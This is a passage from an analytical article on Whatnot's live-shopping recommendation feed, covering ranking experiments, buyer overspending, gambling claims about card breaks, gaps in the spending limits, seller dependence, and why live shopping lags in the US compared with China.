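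Researchers of two-sided markets, which have to attract both buyers and sellers, call this kind of error "interference." One remedy is to divide the marketplace into groups that rarely compete, such as coins and plants, and show each group either the old feed or the new one. Whatnot has many categories, but their sales vary widely, and some buyers shop in several.

Another remedy, a switchback test, gives everyone the new feed for a while, then everyone the old one, and repeats. Users no longer compete with people who have a different feed, but sales vary from evening to evening for many other reasons. If they typically vary by 5% after allowing for the day of the week, the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests gives 16 evenings per version to detect a 5% gain. Detecting a gain of 0.72%, like Taobao's, would take about 770 evenings per version, or more than four years in all. Switching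 every hour would provide more comparisons, but a buyer who spent the week's budget under one feed at 8:00 would lower sales under the other at 9:00.

Whatnot could also randomly assign both buyers and shows to test groups, and use the new ranking only when a test buyer might see a test show. If test buyers placed ten more orders with test shows but nine fewer with other shows, most of the apparent gain would be orders moved from one show to another. This design helps engineers detect such shifts, but they still need a model of how buyers compete to estimate the effect of a full launch.

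An ordinary A/B test may still be the only practical way to evaluate a small improvement in ranking. In that case, Whatnot would do better to treat the result as a rough guide and also track how many items go unsold and how many new sellers make a second sale.

### How much time and money do buyers spend?

Even an accurately measured increase in sales may not be good for buyers. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on people who overspend on Whatnot. Globes published a Hebrew version, *אפליקציית הקניות בלייב שאנשים מתרוששים בה* (2026; roughly, "The live-shopping app where people are going broke"). The article links the problem to fast auctions, which attract people hoping to win sought-after sports cards as well as clothes, tools and food. Whatnot hasn't published how spending is distributed among buyers, so it is unclear how many overspend.

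Buyers seem to use Whatnot heavily. In Modern Retail's *How Whatnot’s AI-powered recommendation system gives it a competitive edge*, Verrilli says they average 95 minutes a day, or about 11 hours a week. He credits the trust and expertise that live sellers provide. He doesn't specify whether the average includes days when a buyer never opens the app.

An earlier interview in Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) gives a very different figure, "upwards of 80 minutes" per week, and adds that the typical buyer makes 12 purchases a week. The 80 minutes was probably also a daily figure, because the speaker called it more than for any social media platform, and 80 minutes a week is only about 11 minutes a day.

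Whatnot's sales and order totals work out to an average of roughly $20 an order. At that price, 12 purchases a week come to about $240, or $12,500 a year. The "typical buyer" is therefore probably a regular customer rather than anyone who has ever bought something. Some regulars may be buying stock to resell, but for someone with an ordinary income, $12,500 a year is a lot to spend.

### Are card breaks a form of gambling?

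Two sets of legal claims allege that some card breaks on Whatnot are unlawful gambling. The first began in March 2026, when the attorney Paul Lesko filed 15 arbitration claims and announced 15 more (Morton, *Whatnot Faces Arbitration Claims as Legal Challenges Mount*). By June he was representing nearly 70 customers (ESPN, *Could box breaking be considered gambling or a lottery?*).

Lesko's filings concern breaks in which a wheel spin, dice roll or card draw decides what each buyer receives, and "repacks", which contain cards that someone has opened and repackaged. The filings allege that both formats break California's lottery law and that Whatnot encourages compulsive spending. They also include racketeering allegations, according to cllct's *Paul Lesko explains why he is taking on Whatnot in court*.

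The second claim is a whistleblower lawsuit that 18 plaintiffs filed in July 2025 against Whatnot and its competitor Fanatics Live. They accuse the companies of running unlicensed lotteries and failing to pay required taxes, and they want Whatnot to disable breaks until it can show they are lawful. California's justice department declined to join the case, so the plaintiffs had until August 2026 to decide whether to continue alone. Neither claim had produced a ruling when ESPN reported on them in June.

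Whatnot denies that its business is gambling. "Gambling isn't allowed on Whatnot, and we strictly enforce this policy," it said. It added that breaks have a long history in card shops, that sellers face consequences for breaking its rules, and that only 4% of its sellers run breaks. The 4% figure doesn't measure breaks' share of spending. If those sellers averaged ten times the sales of other sellers, breaks could account for up to 29% of sales.

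Some of the other side's figures are also hard to interpret. Lesko told ESPN that his clients had spent more than $252 million on Whatnot. That averages $3.6 million each across 70 people and would be more than 1% of everything ever sold on the platform. A few dealers could account for most of it, or the total may include spending by some of the 200 other people who contacted him after the first filings.

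Rick Trachok, who teaches law at Berkeley, told ESPN that gambling needs a wager, chance and a prize, and that breaks could qualify. Armen Vartian, a lawyer who advises breakers, tells clients to make sure every buyer gets something. Whatnot requires that each customer receive at least one card, but a buyer can still pay $50 for a card worth almost nothing.

Rob Veres, a California card dealer who doesn't run breaks, gave the example of a break with 30 spots at $50 each. Buyers pay $1,500 in total for a box that costs $1,100 in his shop. If the cards are worth the shop price, the average buyer gets about $37 of cards for $50, a loss of 27%, compared with an average loss of about 5% on bets in American roulette. Veres competes with breakers for customers, and his box may be unusual, but his example shows how a break can be expensive even when the seller is honest.

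Arbitration may now also cost customers more. Lesko says the terms Whatnot published in March require users to split the costs with the company, whereas they previously paid only an initial filing fee. Users had 30 days to opt out.

### What Whatnot's spending limits can't stop

In 2025, Whatnot launched Account Controls, which let buyers see how much time and money they have spent in a week or month, ask for a reminder at a chosen amount, or set a limit. Once a buyer reaches a limit, Whatnot's staff won't remove it before the period ends.

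A purchase on Whatnot can take a buyer over their spending limit. In an example from the company, a buyer with a $1,000 limit has spent $900 and buys something for $150. Whatnot allows the purchase and blocks only later ones, so the total reaches $1,050.

Bids left in advance can cause a much larger excess, because Whatnot counts the current price toward the limit rather than the buyer's maximum. Suppose a buyer with a $250 limit enters five pre-bids with maximums of $200 each and is winning all five at $10, so the app counts $50. If competitors push every price to $200 and the buyer still wins, the buyer owes $1,000 and can't cancel for having passed the limit.

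Whatnot says it can't feasibly check every bid against every user's limit during live auctions. But it could count the full $200 when the buyer first enters each maximum. This would block some harmless bids, since most people don't expect to win all five auctions, so Whatnot could offer it as an option for buyers who want a firm cap.

The limits also expire after a week or a month, when the buyer has to set a new one, and a buyer can raise or delete a limit at any time before reaching it. Whatnot's week ends at midnight GMT on Saturday, which is 7:00 or 8:00 that evening in New York. A New Yorker who reached a weekly limit on Saturday afternoon could buy again the same evening.

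### What could better targeting add?

Most of these risks come from the auction format and would exist even if the app listed shows at random. A 30-second clock leaves little time to reconsider, and a random break lets buyers hope for a large prize. The Economist's *Are you addicted to shopping?* cites research that links compulsive online shopping to a fear of missing out, which sellers can exploit with time-limited offers. It also cites research from China on how a host's performance and a lively chat can encourage people to buy.

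Another problem of the format is shill bidding, in which a seller or an associate bids without wanting the item, to make a real buyer pay more. Whatnot reported that shill bidding fell by nearly 80% over six months after it expanded enforcement (Morton, *Whatnot Says Shill Bidding Activity Down Nearly 80% After Expanding Enforcement*). User reports of suspected shill bidding fell by only 45%, which could mean that some cases escape detection or that users often suspect genuine bids. A feed that ranks shows partly by expected bids could increase the harm by sending more people to shows with fake bids.

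Better targeting could also increase compulsive spending without anyone intending it. Whatnot trains its feed to predict views, bids and orders, and a person who can't stop buying into breaks is very likely to place another order. An accurate model would keep putting breaks at the top of that person's feed. With more up-to-date data, it could do this within minutes of a loss, when the person may be most tempted to try to win the money back.

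A recent proposed class action alleges that the betting company DraftKings deliberately used machine learning to find gamblers likely to lose more and sent them extra offers, according to *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026). There is no public evidence that Whatnot does this, but the risk exists for any company that combines detailed spending records with personal recommendations.

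An A/B test that measures only total sales can't detect this harm. Suppose the biggest-spending 1% of users account for 30% of sales. If a new feed raises their spending by 3.3% and affects nobody else, total sales rise by about 1%. The same increase could come from many people each finding one more thing they wanted. Whatnot could distinguish the two by checking who spent more, how many reached their limits, and how many asked to cancel.

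Good recommendations can also reduce harm. A collector who wants one particular card may join break after break hoping to get it. If the feed shows them a seller who has that card, they can set a maximum price and know what the money will buy. When buyers near a spending limit they have set, the feed could also stop favouring breaks and give less weight to the chance of another order.

### How much do sellers depend on the feed?

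Better matching can bring sellers buyers who have never heard of them. Whatnot's Top Trends tool also shows sellers what buyers are looking for, based on about 900,000 daily searches, according to Morton. A seller who notices a rise in searches for a certain toy can stock it before the next show.

But Morton also warns that sellers may become more dependent on the system that decides which shows people see. Sellers often buy stock before they know how many viewers will come. If a seller expects 60 viewers and only 20 come, the seller may have to sell goods for less than they paid.

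Whatnot advises sellers to go live often, ship quickly and choose the right category, but it doesn't disclose how much each factor counts, and it regularly changes its recommendation methods. A seller who takes two weeks off can expect to lose ground in feeds that favour recent activity, but can't calculate how much.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the relative importance of each, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Whatnot's EU disclosure lists three parameters: the categories users choose when they sign up, the sellers they follow, and what they have watched or bought. It doesn't give their relative importance, and it leaves out sellers' refund and cancellation rates, which Whatnot's general help page mentions. Whether this disclosure is sufficient depends on how regulators interpret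 Article 27.

One reason to keep the exact ranking weights private is that if sellers knew a bid counted five times as much as a view, some would start more $1 auctions just to collect bids. But secrecy is harder to defend when the company also sells places in the feed, because a seller can't tell whether a low position is due to a poor show or to a crowded market where most competitors are paying for placement.

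Sacra's *Whatnot Ads Increase Effective Take* argues that sellers may need to buy placement to get viewers reliably, and estimates that advertising brings Whatnot's total charges to about 12.5% of sales. That figure is weak evidence of heavy advertising costs, because standard fees alone take 12% of the price of a $50 item and a larger share of cheaper ones.

Sellers could protect themselves better if they knew how often each feed had displayed their shows. Suppose a seller's visits fall by half. If the feed displayed the show half as often, the seller could ask about ranking or buy an ad. If the feed displayed it just as often but fewer people tapped, it would make more sense to try a better picture or different stock first. Whatnot could give sellers those numbers without publishing any of its ranking weights.

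## Has poor discovery kept live shopping from going mainstream in the United States?

Two days after Whatnot announced that it had bought Shaped, PYMNTS published the most ambitious case for the deal, arguing that faster recommendation systems could turn live shopping from a niche into a mainstream channel. In China, live shopping generated about $900 billion in sales in 2025, nearly the size of all US e-commerce, while 68% of consumers in North America have never bought anything through social media. PYMNTS attributes the gap to discovery rather than content. According to the article, thousands of shows run at once, viewers who join late miss items they would have bought, and ordinary recommendation systems are too slow to prevent this.

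This explanation is PYMNTS's own. Fuentes, the only Whatnot executive quoted in the article, spoke more narrowly about making Whatnot's recommendations faster and more personal. Whatnot could benefit from better recommendations even if most Americans avoid live shopping for other reasons.

The 68% figure comes from a survey in NielsenIQ's *The Commerce Revolution*, which asked people whether they had ever bought a product directly through a social media platform. Someone who bought a dress from an ordinary Instagram post would say yes even if they had never watched a live show, while a Whatnot regular might say no because Whatnot is a marketplace. The figure also doesn't measure discovery, since people who said no may never have found a suitable product, or may have found one and not trusted the seller.

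### How large is the gap?

The $900 billion is a market estimate cited in NielsenIQ's report, not the company's own measurement, according to the Chinese version of its press release, CNA's *中國約9,000億美元的直播電商市場規模現已逼近美國電子商務市場規模* (roughly, "China's $900 billion live-commerce market is now approaching the size of US e-commerce"). NielsenIQ doesn't define live commerce precisely, and its discussion includes "microdramas", short serial dramas that carry advertising.

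ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Live-Stream Commerce Surpasses 6 Trillion Yuan* (2026) gives a similar estimate of more than 6 trillion yuan ($826 billion), based on a report by Meione, a company that manages live hosts, and a unit of the state news agency Xinhua. That is about 38% of the 15.97 trillion yuan that China's Ministry of Commerce reports for all online retail in 2025.

$900 billion is about 73% of the 2025 total for US e-commerce, so "nearly the size" is generous. The quarterly Census Bureau figures in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026) add up to $1.23 trillion for that year.

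The research firm EMARKETER forecasts US live shopping sales of $19.76 billion in 2026, up 35%, which implies about $14.6 billion in 2025. The forecast covers products and services ordered through video streams in which a presenter demonstrates them and answers questions in real time, but excludes travel, event tickets and virtual gifts (EMARKETER, 2026). EMARKETER's *FAQ on livestream commerce* puts live shopping at 1.5% of e-commerce in the US and about a third in China. That gap of roughly 20 to 1 does not depend on the $900 billion estimate.

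The US market looks even more disappointing compared with earlier forecasts. Contrary Research cites a 2023 projection that US live sales would reach $67.8 billion by 2026, more than three times EMARKETER's current figure.

Whether live shopping is already mainstream depends on the measure. LaFontaine predicted that retailers and consumers would widely recognise it as mainstream by the end of 2026, according to Net Influencer. EMARKETER expects more than 58 million Americans, about a quarter of the country's online buyers, to make a live purchase this year. That is a large number of buyers, but they still do nearly all their online shopping elsewhere.

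### Does Whatnot have 60% of the market?

In a January 2026 report, Whatnot estimated the live shopping market in North America and Europe at $22 billion and its own share at nearly 60%, according to Briggs (2026) in the trade publication Retail Times. But 60% of $22 billion is $13.2 billion, and Whatnot reported a little over $8 billion in worldwide sales for 2025, which is about 36% of $22 billion.

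A 60% share would fit a market of $13 billion to $14 billion, close to EMARKETER's 2025 estimate for the United States alone. But some of Whatnot's $8 billion came from other countries, so its US share was probably below 55% by that estimate. Whatnot may have calculated the 60% for a narrower group of platforms.

Whatnot had 31% of US "social shopping" sales in February 2024, according to Earnest Analytics data in EMARKETER's *What's Whatnot?*. That category includes TikTok Shop purchases that don't involve a live show, so the figure doesn't measure Whatnot's share of live shopping alone.

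### How much of the gap could a better feed close?

Dividing each country's sales by its number of live shoppers gives a rough idea of where the gap comes from. The US figures are EMARKETER's, calculated back to 2025, and the Chinese figures come from the Xinhua and Meione report.

| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live shoppers | 660 million | 53 million | 12 |
| Sales per shopper | $1,250 | $276 | 4.5 |
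| Total sales | $826 billion | $14.6 billion | 56 |

China has about twelve times as many live shoppers as the United States but only about four times as many people, so the share of people who take part is about three times as high. The true difference in participation could be smaller, because the Chinese figure may include people who watch without buying.

A feed can directly affect only people who have opened the app, so it would mainly change how much each shopper spends. Raising that spending 4.5-fold would take about 150 successive improvements that each increased sales by 1%. None of the live-shopping tests at Kuaishou and Taobao raised sales by that much.

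Those tests may underestimate the value of discovery, because they compared good feeds with slightly better ones over short periods. A newcomer who sees three dull shows may delete the app, while one who finds the right seller may buy every week for years. Larger audiences would also attract more sellers. But to explain most of the gap, these long-term effects would have to be many times larger than anything the tests measured.

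### Why do viewers leave without buying?

The most direct evidence comes from Adobe Express' *The state of live shopping* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US consumers in December 2025. People who had watched live shopping without buying gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Watching only for entertainment | 34% |
| Nothing relevant | 29% |
| Preferred to research products independently | 29% |
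| Prices or deals not good enough | 29% |
| Didn't trust the product or seller | 18% |
| Felt pressured | 9% |

"Nothing relevant" is the closest of these reasons to a discovery problem. Viewers cited it often, but no more often than price or a preference for independent research. Some who cited it may have wanted something that no seller was offering, which a better feed couldn't fix.

The survey can't show why other people never watch. Its respondents also seem unusually keen on live shopping, since 37% had bought something during or shortly after a show, compared with the quarter of online buyers in EMARKETER's forecast. More than half the respondents were millennials.

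### Habits, prices and delivery

EMARKETER analyst Carina Perkins says Chinese consumers open social apps expecting to shop, while people in the US and UK "still primarily view social networks as social". Americans who buy through social media seem to prefer short videos to live ones. In an April 2026 survey, 68% of them said short videos had influenced a purchase, and 29% said the same of live video. Short videos are also available at any time, unlike live auctions.

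Price is another plausible barrier. Chinese shows offer steep discounts, and EMARKETER says Americans see less value in the shows available to them. But the Chinese model may be hard to copy profitably. NielsenIQ reports that brands in China are cutting their spending on live selling because advertising has become expensive. Many now introduce products on shows at a loss, then shift their spending to cheaper channels.

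Delivery is a weaker explanation. China handled 199 billion parcels in 2025, and NielsenIQ notes that the US population is more spread out, but it is referring to delivery in under an hour, which trading card buyers rarely need. Americans also spent $1.23 trillion online in 2025 using existing delivery services. Shipping costs could still matter for cheap goods, since a $4.99 charge adds about 50% to the price of a $10 item.

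### Are there enough good hosts?

China has an industry for finding and training live sellers. Its rules on live commerce, in force since February 2026, include a legal category for agencies that plan shows and represent or train hosts. Meione's star host, Li Jiaqi, has more than 100 million followers, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping* (2026).

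In the Adobe survey, 40% of American brands that hadn't tried live shopping cited limited expertise or confidence, and 42% said they weren't interested.

Hosts also cost more per item sold when few people watch. Morton (2026), in *ThredUp Launches Live Selling On Whatnot, Eyes Bigger Seller Partnership*, reports that the secondhand clothing company ThredUp offers hosts $25 to $30 an hour plus commission. At $30 an hour, a host who sells 60 items an hour costs 50 cents per item before commission, while one who sells five costs $6. Better discovery could therefore make more hosts affordable, so a shortage of hosts may be partly due to poor discovery.

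The supply of hosts is growing without Shaped's help. One in eight Whatnot sellers now sells full-time, and the number of full-time sellers rose 20% in 2025, according to Net Influencer.

### What happened at Meta, TikTok, Amazon and eBay?

Whatnot is defying Silicon Valley's "dismal track record with live shopping", according to The Information. Meta closed live shopping on Facebook in October 2022, saying that viewers were moving to short videos, and on Instagram in March 2023. Meta already had some of the world's most advanced recommendation systems, so it didn't fail for lack of technical skill, but it may have given live shows too little space in its feeds for shoppers to find them.

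TikTok is a better test because its feed displays live shows to people who don't follow the host. Even so, live shows' share of TikTok Shop sales fell from 26% in July 2024 to 18% a year later. Live sales may still have grown, but only if TikTok Shop's total sales rose by more than 44%.

Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2025, TikTok Shop sold more than $500 million of goods in the US, and its 760,000 live sessions drew 1.6 billion views, according to EMARKETER's *Livestream shopping Trends & Statistics*. If 18% of those sales came from live shows, they averaged about six cents per view. Many views probably lasted only seconds, but TikTok clearly had less trouble finding viewers than turning them into buyers. Chinese apps such as Douyin also mix live shopping with other video, so a feed that introduces viewers to new sellers may be necessary for a mass market but not enough to create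 one.

Amazon's experience suggests that trust and delivery are not the main barriers. It has shoppers' payment details, fast delivery and a feed of live shows. In the Adobe survey, 26% of live shoppers named Amazon Live among the platforms they trusted most, second only to TikTok. Yet only 4% of brands said it gave them their best return on live shopping.

Trust in individual sellers may matter more than trust in the platform. Morton reports in *Whatnot 2026 Live Selling Report* that some Whatnot users complain of scams, slow refunds and poor customer support. Whatnot averages 1.8 stars in 340 reviews on the complaints site PissedConsumer, though such sites mostly attract people with a grievance.

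Morton attributes eBay's slower start in live shopping largely to its stricter vetting of sellers. eBay said in late 2025 that its live sales were running at about five times the previous year's rate, but it didn't give a total, so eBay Live could still be small. The growth at least suggests that demand existed before eBay let more sellers in.

### Whatnot grew before it bought Shaped

Whatnot's sales were growing fast before Shaped's engineers arrived, and Net Influencer reports that the number of first-time buyers rose 285% in 2025. So live shopping could grow quickly in the United States without Shaped's technology.

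The number of hours that sellers broadcast rose 186% in the same year, slightly faster than sales, so sales per hour stayed roughly level. If buyers had been struggling to find suitable shows, nearly tripling the supply should have made the search harder and sharply reduced sales per hour. Although Shaped didn't contribute to the growth, better discovery may have, because Whatnot was also improving its own recommendations during this period.

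Marketplace Pulse's *Whatnot Found Live Commerce's Sweet Spot* offers another explanation, that earlier American services chose the wrong categories. Whatnot began with collectibles, where an auction is entertaining and an expert host is useful. A shopper replacing a phone charger has little reason to watch a show. Fashion's low conversion rate on Whatnot fits this explanation, but problems with sizing and discovery could also explain it.

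Whatnot's heaviest users also make its audience seem larger than it is. Americans watched 333 million hours of its shows, presumably in 2025. If American viewers matched the global average of 95 minutes a day, only about 576,000 of them watched on a typical day. In October 2026 Whatnot began its first national advertising campaign to reach a broader audience, according to EMARKETER's *Whatnot Trends & Statistics*. Unlike a better feed, which can help only once people open the app, advertising can reach those who have never heard of Whatnot.

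### How could Whatnot tell which explanation is right?

Whatnot could use the advertising campaign to test this. It could randomly give half of the new users its best personal feed and the other half a list of popular shows, then count how many in each group are still buying after six months. The difference should be large if poor discovery is the main barrier, so similar rates would mean the main barrier is probably something else. The groups would compete for the same goods, which would distort sales totals but should have less effect on a large difference in how many people stay.

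Whatnot could also examine what people saw before they left. If a new user searches for medium denim jackets, sees only three sneaker shows and leaves while such jackets are on sale elsewhere in the app, discovery has failed. If the user watches five suitable jackets sell and never bids, the reason is more likely to be price, trust or habit. Whatnot could then offer some of these users free shipping and others a stronger refund guarantee, and see which group starts buying.

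ThredUp may provide evidence from outside Whatnot, because its hosts will sell from the same warehouses on Whatnot and other live platforms. If the same host sells similar clothes at similar prices on two platforms but does much better on one, the host and the stock can't explain the difference. The platforms' audiences would still differ, so ThredUp would also need to compare how many viewers each feed sent to the host's shows and how many of them bought something.
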